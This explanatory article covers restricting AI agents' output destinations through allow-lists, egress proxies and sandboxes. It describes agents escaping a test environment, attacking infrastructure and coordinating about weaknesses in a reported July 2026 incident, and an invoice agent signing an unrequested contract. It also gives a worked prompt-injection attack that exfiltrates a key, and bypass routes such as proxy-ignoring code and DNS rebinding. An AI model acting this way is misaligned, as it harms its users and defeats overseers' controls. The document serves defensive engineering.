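# Restricting where AI agents can send and write data: allow-lists enforced by infrastructure, and sandboxing

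## Agents, injected instructions and output destinations

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop so that the model can call tools, run code and act on the results. Agents answer email, edit spreadsheets and repair programs, which involves reading material that strangers wrote. An agent can sometimes follow instructions in that material that harm its user, such as an instruction on a web page to send a password somewhere. Developers can try to train or instruct the model to ignore such text. They can also assume that it will sometimes follow the instructions, and limit where its output can go. Network proxies, operating-system sandboxes and gateways in front of tools can all do this by refusing requests to destinations that are not on an approved list.

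### The agent and its harness

Engineers call the software around the model the harness. At each turn, the harness gives the model a text containing the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, a description of the available tools and a record of everything that has happened so far. The model continues the text. If it writes a tool call, the harness carries out the call, adds the result to the text and passes it all back to the model. The loop ends when the model writes a final answer instead. In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim (2026) used a nearly minimal tool call, a short record with the name of a tool, a web address and the content to post there.

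The survey *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) lists planning, tool use, memory and autonomy as the traits that separate agents from models that only answer questions. Tool use matters most for controlling output. The model only produces text. The harness, or a program it has started, opens the network connection or writes the file, so a component other than the model could always block the action.

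### How text can redirect an agent

Prompt injection means placing instructions in material an agent reads so that the model follows them as if its user had given them. Many writers call this "indirect" prompt injection to distinguish it from the direct kind, in which the user is the attacker. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) credits Greshake and colleagues with the first systematic account of the indirect kind. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score a CV. If the applicant has hidden a sentence in it asking for approval, the model may approve the CV.

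Older software had a similar weakness called SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form field and the database executes them. Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the user's data so that the database can never interpret the data as a command. David C doubts that language models will ever have such a fix, because a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, and nothing in that process separates instructions from data. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a privileged program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges for them.

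Developers put tags around each part of the text to mark it as the user's words, the model's own reasoning or the output of a tool, and they train the model to follow instructions from some parts and not from others. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether models keep track of these tags. They wrapped identical passages of web text in each of five tags and trained a simple classifier to tell, from the model's internal activations, which tag surrounded a passage. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tag. They then put user tags around a whole conversation about gardening, including parts in the style of a model's reasoning. Style outweighed the tag in those parts, which the classifier rated 85% likely to be the model's reasoning and 2% likely to be the user's words.

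That result comes from one small open model, gpt-oss-20b, but the same measure also predicted the outcome of 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data. The attempts succeeded 2% of the time where the confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest. This diagnosis is slightly more hopeful than David C's, because a model that did track its tags should resist even unfamiliar attacks. Ye and colleagues think present defences mostly rely on memorised attack patterns instead.

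For example, a coding agent that maintains a company's software may reach a code host, a package registry and its model provider. The code host stores the program and its issues, which are bug reports that outsiders can often file. The registry supplies libraries, and the provider runs the language model, so the harness has to contact it at every turn. The agent's working environment also contains a secret key. An attacker files an issue that describes a plausible bug and adds an instruction to send the key to collector.example, a host the attacker runs. When the user asks the agent to fix the issue, the harness fetches it and adds it to the model's input. The model responds with a call to the tool that runs commands, and the harness runs the command, which sends the key to collector.example.

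OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, a guide for users of its coding agent Codex, describes nearly the same attack. In its example, an issue requests help with a script that sends the latest commit message to an outside server when Codex runs it.

### Output destinations, approved and new

An output destination is anything an agent can send or write data to, including network hosts such as collector.example, file paths, repositories, mailboxes, database tables and message channels. A file counts because somebody may read it later or another program may load it.

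One action can also send data to more destinations than the user intended, even without an attacker. The security benchmark in *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) has 22 tasks in which the user makes a reasonable request to send an email, upload a file to Google Drive, add a row to a spreadsheet or create a document. The data that the agent attaches contains plain-text credentials. The agent sends them out in the arguments of the tool call, and the local log of tool calls stores a second copy.

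An agent can leak data without making a tool call. Rapid7, a security company, describes a 2026 flaw in the Codex desktop app for macOS, which automatically fetched and displayed images from web addresses in the model's answers. An injected instruction could lead the model to write an image address that contained secret data and pointed to the attacker's server, and fetching the image would send the data there. The designers presumably assumed that displaying an answer to the user sends no data elsewhere. Rapid7 knows of no real attacks that used the flaw. To cover such cases, restrictions on where an agent can send data have to include image requests made by the app itself.

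An approved destination is one that somebody with authority over the agent has put on a list in advance. Every other destination is new. For the coding agent, the code host, the registry and the model provider are approved, and collector.example is new. Approval does not guarantee safety, because an approved code host may well have attackers among its customers. Approval also does not depend on how trustworthy a name looks. Rahman and Kim tried two injected instructions whose destinations had names resembling that of the one trusted host, and gpt-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, sent the secret there in 40% and 70% of trials. A program that compares host names exactly would not mistake either name for the trusted one.

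### Where a restriction can sit

The key would not have reached collector.example if the model had not written the command, the harness had not run it, or the network had blocked the connection.

The simplest restriction is an instruction to the model never to send the key anywhere except to a trusted host. Rahman and Kim tested such an instruction with a fake secret and tools that recorded the model's calls without executing them. GPT-4o leaked nothing in response to plainly worded injections, with or without the instruction. When the injected text presented the leak as a routine technical requirement, the model leaked the secret in 31.9% of trials with the instruction and 38.1% without it, a smaller gap than they had seen between identical runs. A stricter version that forbade passing on the secret "in any form" brought the rate to zero in 120 trials. A version that named specific forbidden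 behaviours but lacked those three words had a leak rate of 48.8%. This sensitivity to one phrase is more worrying than the percentages themselves, which are a poor guide to current systems because the test agent took only a single step and the model is old.

A check inside the harness inspects each tool call before it runs. The check is ordinary code and does not follow the instructions in the issue, so an attacker cannot get past it by rewording them. Its value depends on what it inspects. Rahman and Kim wrote a check that searched outgoing calls for the secret, then had the injected text ask for the secret in various encodings. The secret still leaked in 50.0% of trials, compared with 56.7% with no check. An improved version decoded all the encodings they had anticipated but missed another one every time. When the check looked only at the destination, no leaks were counted, but they point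 out that the test guaranteed this result because it counted only leaks to untrusted hosts, and the check refused all untrusted hosts.

Even a destination check can miss connections if it runs in the harness. The harness can check the command it is about to run, but may not be able to monitor what the command does next. Suppose the coding agent asks to run the project's tests and the attacker has altered one of them. The test connects to collector.example itself, so the address appears in no tool call. Code that runs under the same account as the harness may also be able to change the harness's settings.

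This is why there is interest in an enforcement point outside both, meaning a component such as a kernel, firewall, proxy or tool gateway that permits or refuses actions. If all traffic has to pass through it, it can stop a request from the altered test just as it can stop one from the agent. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* separates the sandbox, which limits what commands can technically do, from the approval policy, which governs when Codex must stop and ask. The network rules also apply to any script or subprocess that a command starts. For tools in general, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) puts a gateway in control of access. The gateway lists the tools the task needs, and the model can't gain access to a tool by naming it in its output. On this view, training and instructions may make hijacking rarer, but the damage depends on the authority a hijacked agent still has.

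### Allow-lists and default deny

An allow-list names permitted destinations, and a deny-list names forbidden ones. An allow-list needs default deny, the rule that a request fails unless a policy expressly permits it. Without that rule, the list has no effect on hosts it omits. A deny-list would protect the key only if its author had known about collector.example before the attack, and an attacker can always register another name. David C makes the same objection to filters that look for known hostile phrases in a model's input, because an attack can be rephrased in endless ways.

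In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) made the classic argument for default deny, which they called fail-safe defaults and credited to E. Glaser in 1965. A mistake in a mechanism that grants permission tends to cause a refusal, which someone soon notices, while a mistake in a mechanism that excludes access tends to let something through, which may go unnoticed in normal use. If the coding agent's owner forgets to put the package registry on an allow-list, the build breaks that afternoon. If she relies on a deny-list and leaves out collector.example, the build still works, so she may not notice that the agent can send data there.

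When a user turns on Codex's proxy, it starts with no permitted external destinations, and a deny rule always overrides an allow rule. OpenAI also lets the user enter a bare asterisk in the allow-list, which matches any public host that no rule denies and so makes the allow-list work as a deny-list.

Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege, that every program should run with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", also bears on what goes on the list and when it applies. OpenAI's ready-made list for common dependencies has about seventy domains, including the main package sites for Python, Ruby and Java as well as google.com and microsoft.com. It spares users some trial and error, but few projects need all of it. David C relays a stricter rule, from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model processing information from some party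 should drop to that party's privileges. Under that rule, the coding agent would lose access to the secret key as soon as it opened a stranger's issue.

Complete mediation requires a check on every access to every object, and Saltzer and Schroeder included access during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. Codex's cloud tasks, for example, start with set-up scripts that have full internet access and can read the configured secrets. OpenAI removes the secrets before the agent takes over, and by default the agent then works offline. This protects the secrets from an instruction injected in an issue, but a hostile package that ran during set-up could read them and send them out over the internet. Saltzer and Schroeder did not consider their principles absolute rules, but they saw a violation as a sign of possible trouble and a reason to review the design.

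### The reference monitor and the confinement problem

A precursor of the enforcement point appears in Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), a report for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Existing defences mostly kept outsiders away from the machine. Anderson's panel worried about a malicious user who had legitimate access and could run their own programs. An agent that has just followed instructions injected into an issue is in much the same position, since it has valid credentials but is acting for the attacker.

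The panel's answer was the reference monitor, which checks every reference by any program to any other program, data or device against a list of authorised kinds of reference. One can picture the list as a matrix with a row for each user or program, a column for each object and privileges such as "read" or "write" in the cells. Anderson set three requirements for the hardware and software that implement it:

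- It must be tamper-proof, since its checks are worthless if a program can alter them.
- It must always run. If it steps aside for certain programs, they become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the other requirements themselves.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing, because otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

Anderson applied these requirements to a commercial system of the day, the HIS 635 computer with the GCOS III operating system. A hardware register confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But the program relied on the supervisor, the core of the operating system, for input and output, and most of the supervisor ran with that check suspended. The supervisor did not qualify as the monitor itself, because with its supporting software it came to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse, and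 testers had already broken into it several times. A harness can fail in the same way if it acts for the model with wider permissions than the model's task requires. A language model that judges outgoing requests does worse on the third requirement, because nobody can test one completely.

A reference monitor controls what a program may access. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how to stop a program from passing on data that it is allowed to read. He described a customer who gives private data to a service that someone else owns. If the service works badly, the customer can complain and point to the wrong output, but if it leaks the data to its owner, the customer will generally see no sign of it. Lampson called the task of preventing such leaks the confinement problem. The coding agent's user is in the customer's position, and the author of the poisoned issue is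 in the service owner's.

Lampson listed ways a service could leak data. It could write the data to a file in its owner's directory, send it in a message to one of its owner's programs, or encode it in the bill, which the owner has to receive. It could also vary its load on the machine in a pattern that another program could measure. This is an example of what he called a covert channel, one not intended to carry information at all. A confined program also had to be memoryless, because it could otherwise store the data and hand it over on a later call, but many current agents are designed to keep memory between sessions.

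The simplest rule that would guarantee confinement is total isolation, which forbids the program to call any other program. Lampson judged this "quite impractical", and it would prevent the coding agent from even contacting its model provider. He replaced it with a rule he called transitivity, which requires that any program a confined program calls must also be confined if the customer does not trust it. The coding agent's user cannot confine the code host, the registry or the model provider. Each is on the allow-list because the user trusts it not to leak the key or help the agent leak it.

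## The case for a limit outside the model

The coding agent's user cannot confine the code host as Lampson required, so an allow-list cannot guarantee that the key stays secret. It can support a narrower guarantee about which destinations the agent's output reaches, and that guarantee holds whatever the model does.

### The guarantee and its conditions

Suppose that every output an agent produces during a session passes through an enforcement point, which the agent can neither change nor avoid and which blocks any output whose destination is not on the allow-list. Then the agent's output can reach only destinations on the allow-list, because the enforcement point would block anything sent elsewhere.

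None of these conditions depends on the model. Even if instructions injected into an issue lead the model to treat collector.example as the company's backup server, it still cannot send the key there. Testing the model cannot give the same assurance, because an attacker may write something that no tester tried. An engineer relying on the guarantee needs evidence about the enforcement point, which is ordinary software that people can inspect.

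The conditions resemble Anderson's requirements for a reference monitor, and they are hard to meet. *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, by NVIDIA's AI Red Team, explains why an application struggles to check every output. The application can inspect a tool call before running it, but it cannot see into the subprocess that the call starts. Attackers often exploit this by using an approved tool to reach a restricted one. The team therefore wants the operating system to apply the controls, so that they cover every process in the sandbox, however it started. Data can also leave through name resolution, which turns host names into network addresses, so the team recommends limiting it to designated servers.

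An agent can also undermine a limit by editing it. Many coding agents keep settings, including lists of permitted commands, in files inside the workspace where the agent writes code. An injected instruction could lead the agent to loosen those settings. Some of these files define hooks, commands that the harness runs automatically at certain events, often outside the sandbox. NVIDIA recommends blocking the agent from writing to any such file, even with the user's approval, and leaving the user to make changes by hand.

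OpenAI drew a similar lesson in its technical report on a July 2026 incident, in which its agents escaped a test environment through a package service they were allowed to use. The company added controls to stop workloads, or services they have compromised, from changing their own network boundaries.

The enforcement point must also check where an output will actually go. Some command-line programs read web addresses from a configuration file, and an agent that can overwrite that file can redirect sensitive data to an attacker. The command itself doesn't change, so a check that reads only the command would approve it. A proxy that receives the connection can compare the actual host with the allow-list.

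Even if all the conditions hold, D contains only the destinations that the output reaches directly. An approved service might forward the data elsewhere, or the attacker might have an account with that service.

### An illustrative calculation

In practice, nobody can be certain that the conditions hold. A small calculation, using invented figures and treating the events as independent, shows how much this matters.

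Let a be the chance that the agent follows an injected instruction, h the chance that the enforcement has a gap, f the chance that a single try finds the gap, and n the number of tries the agent makes. The risk that the agent's output reaches a new destination is then

a · h · (1 − (1 − f)^n)

The part in the outer brackets is the chance that at least one of the n tries finds the gap. Suppose a = 0.05, h = 0.1 and f = 0.001. With one try, the risk is 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.000005, or five in a million. With 1,000 tries, the chance of finding the gap rises to about 0.63 and the risk to about 0.0032. However many tries the agent makes, the risk cannot exceed a · h, which is 0.005. Even if the attacker's text worked every time (a = 1), the risk could not exceed h. With imperfect enforcement, the guarantee is therefore that the worst case depends on the enforcement point and not on the model.

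Now let s be the chance that an approved destination serves the attacker, for example because the attacker can read what the agent posts there. The attack then fails only if the approved destinations are useless to the attacker and the agent finds no gap. The total risk is

a · (1 − (1 − s) · (1 − h · (1 − (1 − f)^n)))

With s = 0.2, the figures are:

| Situation | Risk of reaching a new destination | Risk of a leak by either route |
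|---|---|---|
| No allow-list | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Allow-list, 1 try | 0.000005 | 0.0100 |
| Allow-list, 1,000 tries | 0.0032 | 0.0125 |
| Allow-list, no gap | 0 | 0.0100 |

An allow-list cuts the total from 0.05 to about 0.01. Better enforcement then lowers it only a little, because most of the remaining risk comes from the approved destinations. Closing every gap would lower the 1,000-try figure from 0.0125 to 0.0100, while halving s would lower it to about 0.0078. On these numbers, a team with a working proxy should probably review its approved hosts next.

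The assumption of independence favors the defender. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts that agents in the July incident left each other messages about the weaknesses they had found, so one agent's success raised the chances of the rest. Gaps in two layers of enforcement may also be related. If each layer has a gap with probability 0.1, both have one with probability 0.01 when the gaps are independent, but the second layer adds almost nothing when both run the same faulty software. A more capable model may also be harder to fool and better at finding gaps, which would push a and f in opposite directions.

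Of the four quantities in the first formula, a is the best measured. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models. About 3% of the attempts succeeded. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both released in 2025, so the invented value of 0.05 is within the measured range. These rates are averages over good and bad attempts, so a skilled attacker would presumably do better.

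Even the lowest rate gives limited protection if the attacker can keep trying. At 0.5% per attempt, about 140 independent attempts give a 50% chance that at least one succeeds, and someone who can file one issue with a code host can usually file more.

In *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026) built a web application with a language model inside it and tested whether an attacker could make it send requests it should not send. Here too, susceptibility varied substantially across the seven models tested, but they traced the weakness to the application, which let the model's output determine where requests went. In the formula, changing the model changes a, but the application still has no limit on what follows.

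### Removing the outgoing channel

Willison (2025), the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", reached the same conclusion in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* by asking what an attacker needs. To steal data, the attacker needs an agent with all three of these capabilities: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. The coding agent has them all, since it holds a key, reads strangers' issues and can open network connections.

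The outgoing channel is often easier to give up than access to private data or exposure to untrusted content. Willison notes that access to private data is one of the most common reasons for having tools at all, and an agent has to read bug reports to fix the bugs. But few tasks require it to contact an unknown host.

Vendors seem to have made the same choice. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers demonstrated this kind of theft, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to Microsoft 365 Copilot in June 2025. He reports that the vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by closing the route the data took out. This is decent evidence of what engineers trust under pressure, although it comes from one person's list and does not show how many of the fixes lasted.

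It also does not help people who assemble their own agents from different vendors' tools, because no single vendor controls the combination. Willison's example is GitHub's official server for connecting agents to its service. An agent using the server could read public issues, read private repositories and create pull requests, which are proposed changes that other people can see. An allow-list containing only GitHub would have permitted all three actions.

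Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's idea and turns it into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- [A] it processes untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it changes state or communicates externally.

Under Meta's rule, an agent that needs all three properties should not run autonomously and needs supervision, such as a person who approves its actions. Property C is broader than Willison's external communication because it also covers an agent that deletes a record without sending any data out. Meta presents the rule as a stopgap until research makes it possible to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably.

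Meta's example is Email-Bot, an assistant that manages a user's inbox. An attacker sends a spam message instructing the bot to gather private emails and forward them to the attacker. The designer could remove A by letting the bot read mail only from trusted senders, or B by running it without access to real data. To remove C, the designer could let it send mail only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft.

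However, Email-Bot still communicates externally even with a list of trusted recipients. Meta counts an allow-list as removing the outgoing channel, which is reasonable only if the trusted recipients are no use to the attacker. This amounts to treating s as zero in the calculation above. That may be nearly right for an inbox assistant that writes to the user's colleagues, but it is probably wrong for a coding agent that posts to a public code host.

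Meta's own coding example avoids the problem by removing A. Its agent can access and change production systems, but a filter admits only material from known authors. The coding agent in the earlier example could not work this way, because its job includes reading reports from strangers. It could instead switch properties partway through a session, which Meta also describes. The agent first reads from the internet with no access to private data. It then gains that access, and the harness permanently disables external communication. An injected instruction may still be in the agent's input after the switch, but the agent can no longer send the data out.

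Meta does not claim that following the rule makes an agent safe. A user may approve a warning without reading it, and the rule does not address an agent's own mistakes or false information in its answers.

### The case for working on the model

Filters and model-side defences have done badly in adaptive testing, in which attackers adjust their attempts to the defence they face. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed 12 of these defences, most with success rates above 90%. Willison was already suspicious of products that claimed to catch 95% of attacks, which he called a failing grade in web security. Nasr and colleagues still recommend detectors as a limited part of a broader defence, because they are easy to deploy and stop some unsophisticated attacks.

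The better argument for working on the model is that every term in the formula contains a, the rate at which an agent follows injected instructions. If training halves a, it halves every figure in the table, including the risk from approved destinations, which better enforcement cannot reduce. Monitoring also helps, by limiting n, the number of tries. If a monitor stopped the agent after 10 tries instead of 1,000, the risk of reaching a new destination would fall from about 0.0032 to 0.00005.

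A list of allowed destinations also doesn't prevent many harms. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a recurring public competition run by the security company Gray Swan in which people try to make agents leak private data, destroy data, compromise systems or make unintended payments. An agent can delete a company's records in a database it has permission to use, or pay the wrong person through an approved payment service.

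OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes a case with no attacker. An agent that processes invoices discovers that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so that its work can continue. The vendor and the amount may both be within the agent's limits, but renewing means signing a contract, which nobody asked it to do. An employee would probably recognise this as a new commitment and ask first. A well-trained model might too, but a network proxy would detect only a permitted connection to the payment service.

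A defender of outside limits can answer that this calls for a different outside limit, such as requiring a person to approve any new contract, which OpenAI recommends. But somebody has to anticipate a case to write a rule for it, and agents are useful partly because they handle cases that nobody anticipated. This is the strongest reason to want good judgement in the model as well. OpenAI writes in its guide that "Instructions may guide behavior; independent controls provide containment," and does not treat the model's judgement as a substitute for enforcement.

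The most striking figure in favour of model-side measures comes from OpenAI's investigation of the July incident. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software, and some that were stuck on hard tasks attacked the surrounding infrastructure to look for answers. OpenAI then built an evaluation to measure how readily a model does this. In preliminary experiments published in August 2026, it compared its production harness and system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) with the lighter, generic prompts it uses in research. It found that the propensity to compromise infrastructure "can drop over 100x" with the production set-up.

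If that held generally, it would be a larger improvement than most security measures offer. However, OpenAI reported the ratio without the number of runs or the underlying rates, and it described the harness as ChatGPT's in one passage and Codex's in another. The harness and the prompt changed together, so the result does not show which of them mattered. The biggest limitation is that the test measured what models did on their own when a task was difficult, with no attacker writing text to overcome the system prompt. The result therefore does not justify dividing the a in the formula by 100. Even at a = 0.0005, an attacker who made 1,000 independent attempts would have about a 39% chance of at least one success.

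OpenAI also tested its monitoring on records of the incident. Its auto-review system, a second model that examines risky tool calls before they run, would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. A monitor that reads the models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, an outside company. Neither was running on these evaluations. The results suggest that monitoring could have considerably reduced the number of attempts, but OpenAI had improved its monitoring for this kind of behaviour with hindsight, and an unfamiliar attack may be harder to catch.

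Even with its 100-fold result, OpenAI announced in the same report that it was restricting its research systems' outgoing connections to a tightly controlled set of approved destinations, enforced by gateways and separate firewalls.

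## How a network allow-list is enforced

An egress proxy usually enforces the allow-list for network traffic. The proxy is a program outside the agent's environment that makes connections on the agent's behalf. A firewall blocks any outbound traffic that bypasses the proxy.

### Two requests, step by step

Suppose that the coding agent and its commands run in a container, an isolated environment on a larger machine. The code host is at code.example. The container's settings tell programs to send their web traffic to the proxy, and the firewall permits connections only to the proxy's address. The agent begins by running a program that reads the project's issues from code.example:

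1. The program does not look up the address of code.example itself, because its settings send it to the proxy. It connects to the proxy and asks for code.example.
2. The firewall checks where the connection is going, finds the proxy's address and lets it through.
3. The proxy finds code.example on the allow-list. It looks up the address, checks that it belongs to the public internet and connects.
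4. The program and the code host exchange encrypted data through the proxy. The issues come back, and the harness adds them to the model's input.

The agent then runs the project's tests, one of which the attacker has altered to send the key to collector.example. If the altered test uses the proxy, the firewall allows the connection because it also goes to the proxy's address. The proxy finds no rule for collector.example and refuses the request without looking up the name or contacting the host. If the test tries to connect directly, the firewall blocks it.

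The order of these checks matters because the lookup itself can carry data out, usually to a name server that the domain's owner chose. In this set-up the container never needs to look up outside names, and the container's owner can block these lookups. OpenShell, NVIDIA's software for running agents in sandboxes, also uses a proxy that looks up a name only after the policy has allowed the connection, according to NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance*.

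The agent sees a refusal as an ordinary error. NVIDIA's OpenShell tutorial, *Write Your First Sandbox Network Policy*, shows a command-line program trying to contact GitHub from a sandbox with no network rules. The program reports that the proxy returned code 403 ("forbidden"). A harness would pass that message to the model like any other tool result. A blocked direct connection is harder to interpret, because the program may report only that the network is unreachable, or wait until it times out.

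*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes a proxy that returns a reason with the 403 error when it blocks a request, so that tools fail at once instead of hanging. An agent doing honest work can then tell its user which host is missing from the allow-list. A hijacked agent also learns which rule stopped it, but this should matter little if the agent cannot change the rules.

### What each kind of rule can distinguish

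A rule can act on the address of a connection, the host name the program looked up to get that address, the name the program gives the proxy, or the full request after the proxy has decrypted it. The table applies each kind of rule to three attempts to send out the key. In the first, the agent sends the key to collector.example, which the attacker runs at its own address. In the second, collector.example shares an address with an approved host, which is common among customers of large content delivery networks. In the third, the agent writes the key to a repository the attacker owns on code.example.

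| What the rule checks | collector.example at its own address | collector.example at a shared address | Attacker's repository on code.example |
|---|---|---|---|
| IP address | Refused | Allowed | Allowed |
| Resolved host name | Refused | Allowed once the approved name has resolved to that address | Allowed |
| Host name given to the proxy | Refused | Refused if the program gives the true name | Allowed |
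| Full request after decryption | Refused | Refused if the proxy also checks the host named in the request | Refused if the rules cover paths |

Address rules are the easiest to run, because an ordinary firewall can apply them without reading the contents of the traffic. They work well for a destination whose address the owner controls, such as the proxy, but badly for public services, which often have many addresses and change them without notice. A fixed list will eventually block the real service, and it may still permit an address that now belongs to someone else. OpenAI supplies a sample container for Codex with a firewall allow-list, but calls it a starting point. It tells users who depend on the container for isolation to refresh the addresses as DNS records expire, or to use a firewall that follows DNS lookups itself.

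*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) includes a firewall of that kind in its reference architecture for agents that help run Kubernetes, a system that manages containers across many machines. The architecture uses Cilium, networking software that can read the answers from a name server and permit the addresses returned for approved names. When a service moves to a new address, the next lookup updates the rule.

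The paper's sample policy lets the agent's container query the cluster's name server, contact the gateway in front of its tools, and make encrypted connections to one Amazon host that serves the model. It blocks all other connections, including direct ones to the interface that controls the cluster, so the agent can change the cluster only through the gateway. Code that the agent writes runs in separate sandboxes, which typically have no external access.

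The first entry in this short list, the rule for the name server, has a wildcard that lets the agent look up any name. The paper assumes that an attacker fully controls the agent, and the attacker could use these lookups to send data out. Podala Narasimha presents the policies as illustrations, and an owner could limit lookups to the names the agent needs.

Support for name-based rules also varies by cloud provider. Podala Narasimha reports that Microsoft's Kubernetes service offers them as a paid add-on, with a warning of possible slowdowns above roughly 1,000 requests per second from one pod (a group of containers that run together). Google's version tracks at most 50 addresses per name. Amazon's built-in network policies do not support host names, so its customers need Cilium or a compulsory proxy. The paper gives no overhead measurements of its own.

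An ordinary egress proxy still works when a host's address changes, because the program gives the proxy the host's name before sending any encrypted data. A proxy takes more work than a firewall rule, since somebody has to operate it and direct programs to it, but it doesn't have to decrypt the traffic. However, the proxy relies on the program to supply the name. Anthropic, the developer of Claude Code, warns in its guide to deploying agents securely that code can sometimes use an approved name to reach a different host if the proxy does not inspect the encrypted traffic.

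### Looking inside encrypted requests

TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, normally prevents a proxy from reading what the program and the code host send each other. The code host proves its identity to the program with a certificate. TLS inspection replaces the single encrypted connection between them with two. The proxy presents its own certificate for code.example to the program, decrypts the request and checks it against the rules. It then re-encrypts the request and sends it to the real code host over the second connection.

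The program accepts the proxy's certificate only if it trusts the authority that issued it. Someone therefore has to install that authority's certificate in the agent's environment, and different programs look for it in different places. OpenShell creates a new authority for each sandbox and uses six separate settings to direct tools such as Node.js, curl and Git to its certificate. Anthropic also lists certificate management as a complication of this approach.

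Some connections cannot pass through an inspecting proxy. For example, a service may require the client to present its own certificate, which the proxy cannot do for the client. OpenShell lets the owner exempt such a host from inspection, but NVIDIA warns that the proxy then cannot check individual requests or insert credentials. Inspection also makes the proxy a more valuable target, because anyone who takes it over can read all the agent traffic it inspects.

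In May 2026, NVIDIA's *Customize Sandbox Policies* described an OpenShell proxy that let traffic through without inspecting it unless the owner had specified a protocol for the host. By November, the proxy decrypted web traffic by default and required the host named inside each request to match the approved destination. This closes the gap Anthropic describes, but without further rules the agent can still send any web request to that host.

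### Making the proxy compulsory

Programs usually get their proxy settings from environment variables, which are values that a process passes to the programs it starts. A program doesn't have to follow these settings. Anthropic says that most common tools do, including curl, npm and Git, but that the built-in fetch function in Node.js ignores them by default. The altered test could be written to ignore them.

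If the firewall did not block direct connections, the test would reach collector.example on its first try. In the earlier calculation, h and f would both be about 1, and the risk of reaching a new destination would be a, the same as with no allow-list. An owner could easily miss this because well-behaved programs would still use the proxy, and the proxy's logs would look normal.

OpenShell blocks direct connections differently in each environment. With Docker and Podman, two common container systems, it disables the container's network and connects the container to the proxy's supervisor through a channel on the same machine. It gives virtual machines no network device. On Kubernetes, a network policy permits only the protected channel. For cloud deployments, Anthropic recommends a private network with no route to the internet and a firewall that blocks all outgoing traffic except to the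 proxy.

In the Kubernetes version, a network policy has no effect unless the cluster's networking software enforces it, so NVIDIA tells operators to verify that theirs does. If it does not, the sandbox has one fewer independent barrier.

Codex has a similar trap on a user's own computer. Network access for commands and the proxy are both off by default. OpenAI states that if the user turns on network access but not the proxy, commands get unrestricted direct access. A newer way to configure Codex, described in OpenAI's *Permissions*, still gives full network access by default once a user enables the network, and OpenAI advises most users to add domain rules. Those rules cover only the commands Codex runs. Connectors to other apps, remote tool servers and browser control have separate settings, so data could leave through one of them without passing through the proxy.

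Blocking direct traffic can cause confusing failures. In *Codex internet access not working*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, someone reports that a Node.js program in a cloud task got a network-unreachable error when connecting to api.openai.com, although the host was on the allow-list. The user suspected a fault in the allow-list, but a fetch call that ignored the proxy settings would produce the same error. One remedy is to have the network redirect connections to a transparent proxy, which works even for programs that aren't configured to use a proxy.

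A compulsory proxy also needs protection against requests for internal machines. It often sits on a network with databases and other services that the container cannot reach, and an attacker could try to make it fetch data from them. Proxies guard against this by checking the IP address each name resolves to. OpenShell always refuses addresses that point back to the machine itself, as well as the range cloud services use to give credentials to their machines. Codex refuses private addresses by default, even when the name that resolves to one is on the allow-list.

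A hostile name server can get around this check through DNS rebinding, in which it gives a harmless address when the proxy checks the name and a private one when the proxy connects. OpenAI describes Codex's protection against this as best-effort. Full prevention would require Codex to connect to the exact address it checked, so OpenAI recommends additional controls at a lower level of the network for anyone who expects hostile name servers.

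### Rules by method and path

Once a proxy can read requests, it can allow some uses of a host and block others. Every web request has a method, such as GET to retrieve data or POST to submit it, and a path that identifies the resource. NVIDIA's tutorial then gives its sandbox read-only access to GitHub. A GET request succeeds, but a POST that would create an issue fails with a message identifying the forbidden method and path. A rule like this would stop the coding agent from posting the key in a comment.

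The cloud version of OpenAI's Codex offers a simpler limit. Users can restrict an environment to the HTTP methods GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, the last two of which retrieve information about a resource. Requests that use other methods fail, even to approved hosts.

However, a GET request can still send data out in its web address, as in the image flaw that Rapid7 described. Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) introduces outbound Workers, small programs that handle a sandbox's outgoing requests. It includes an example, meant only to show how the product works, that allows GET requests to any host and refuses and logs all other requests. An owner who copied it unchanged would still let the agent send the key to collector.example in a web address.

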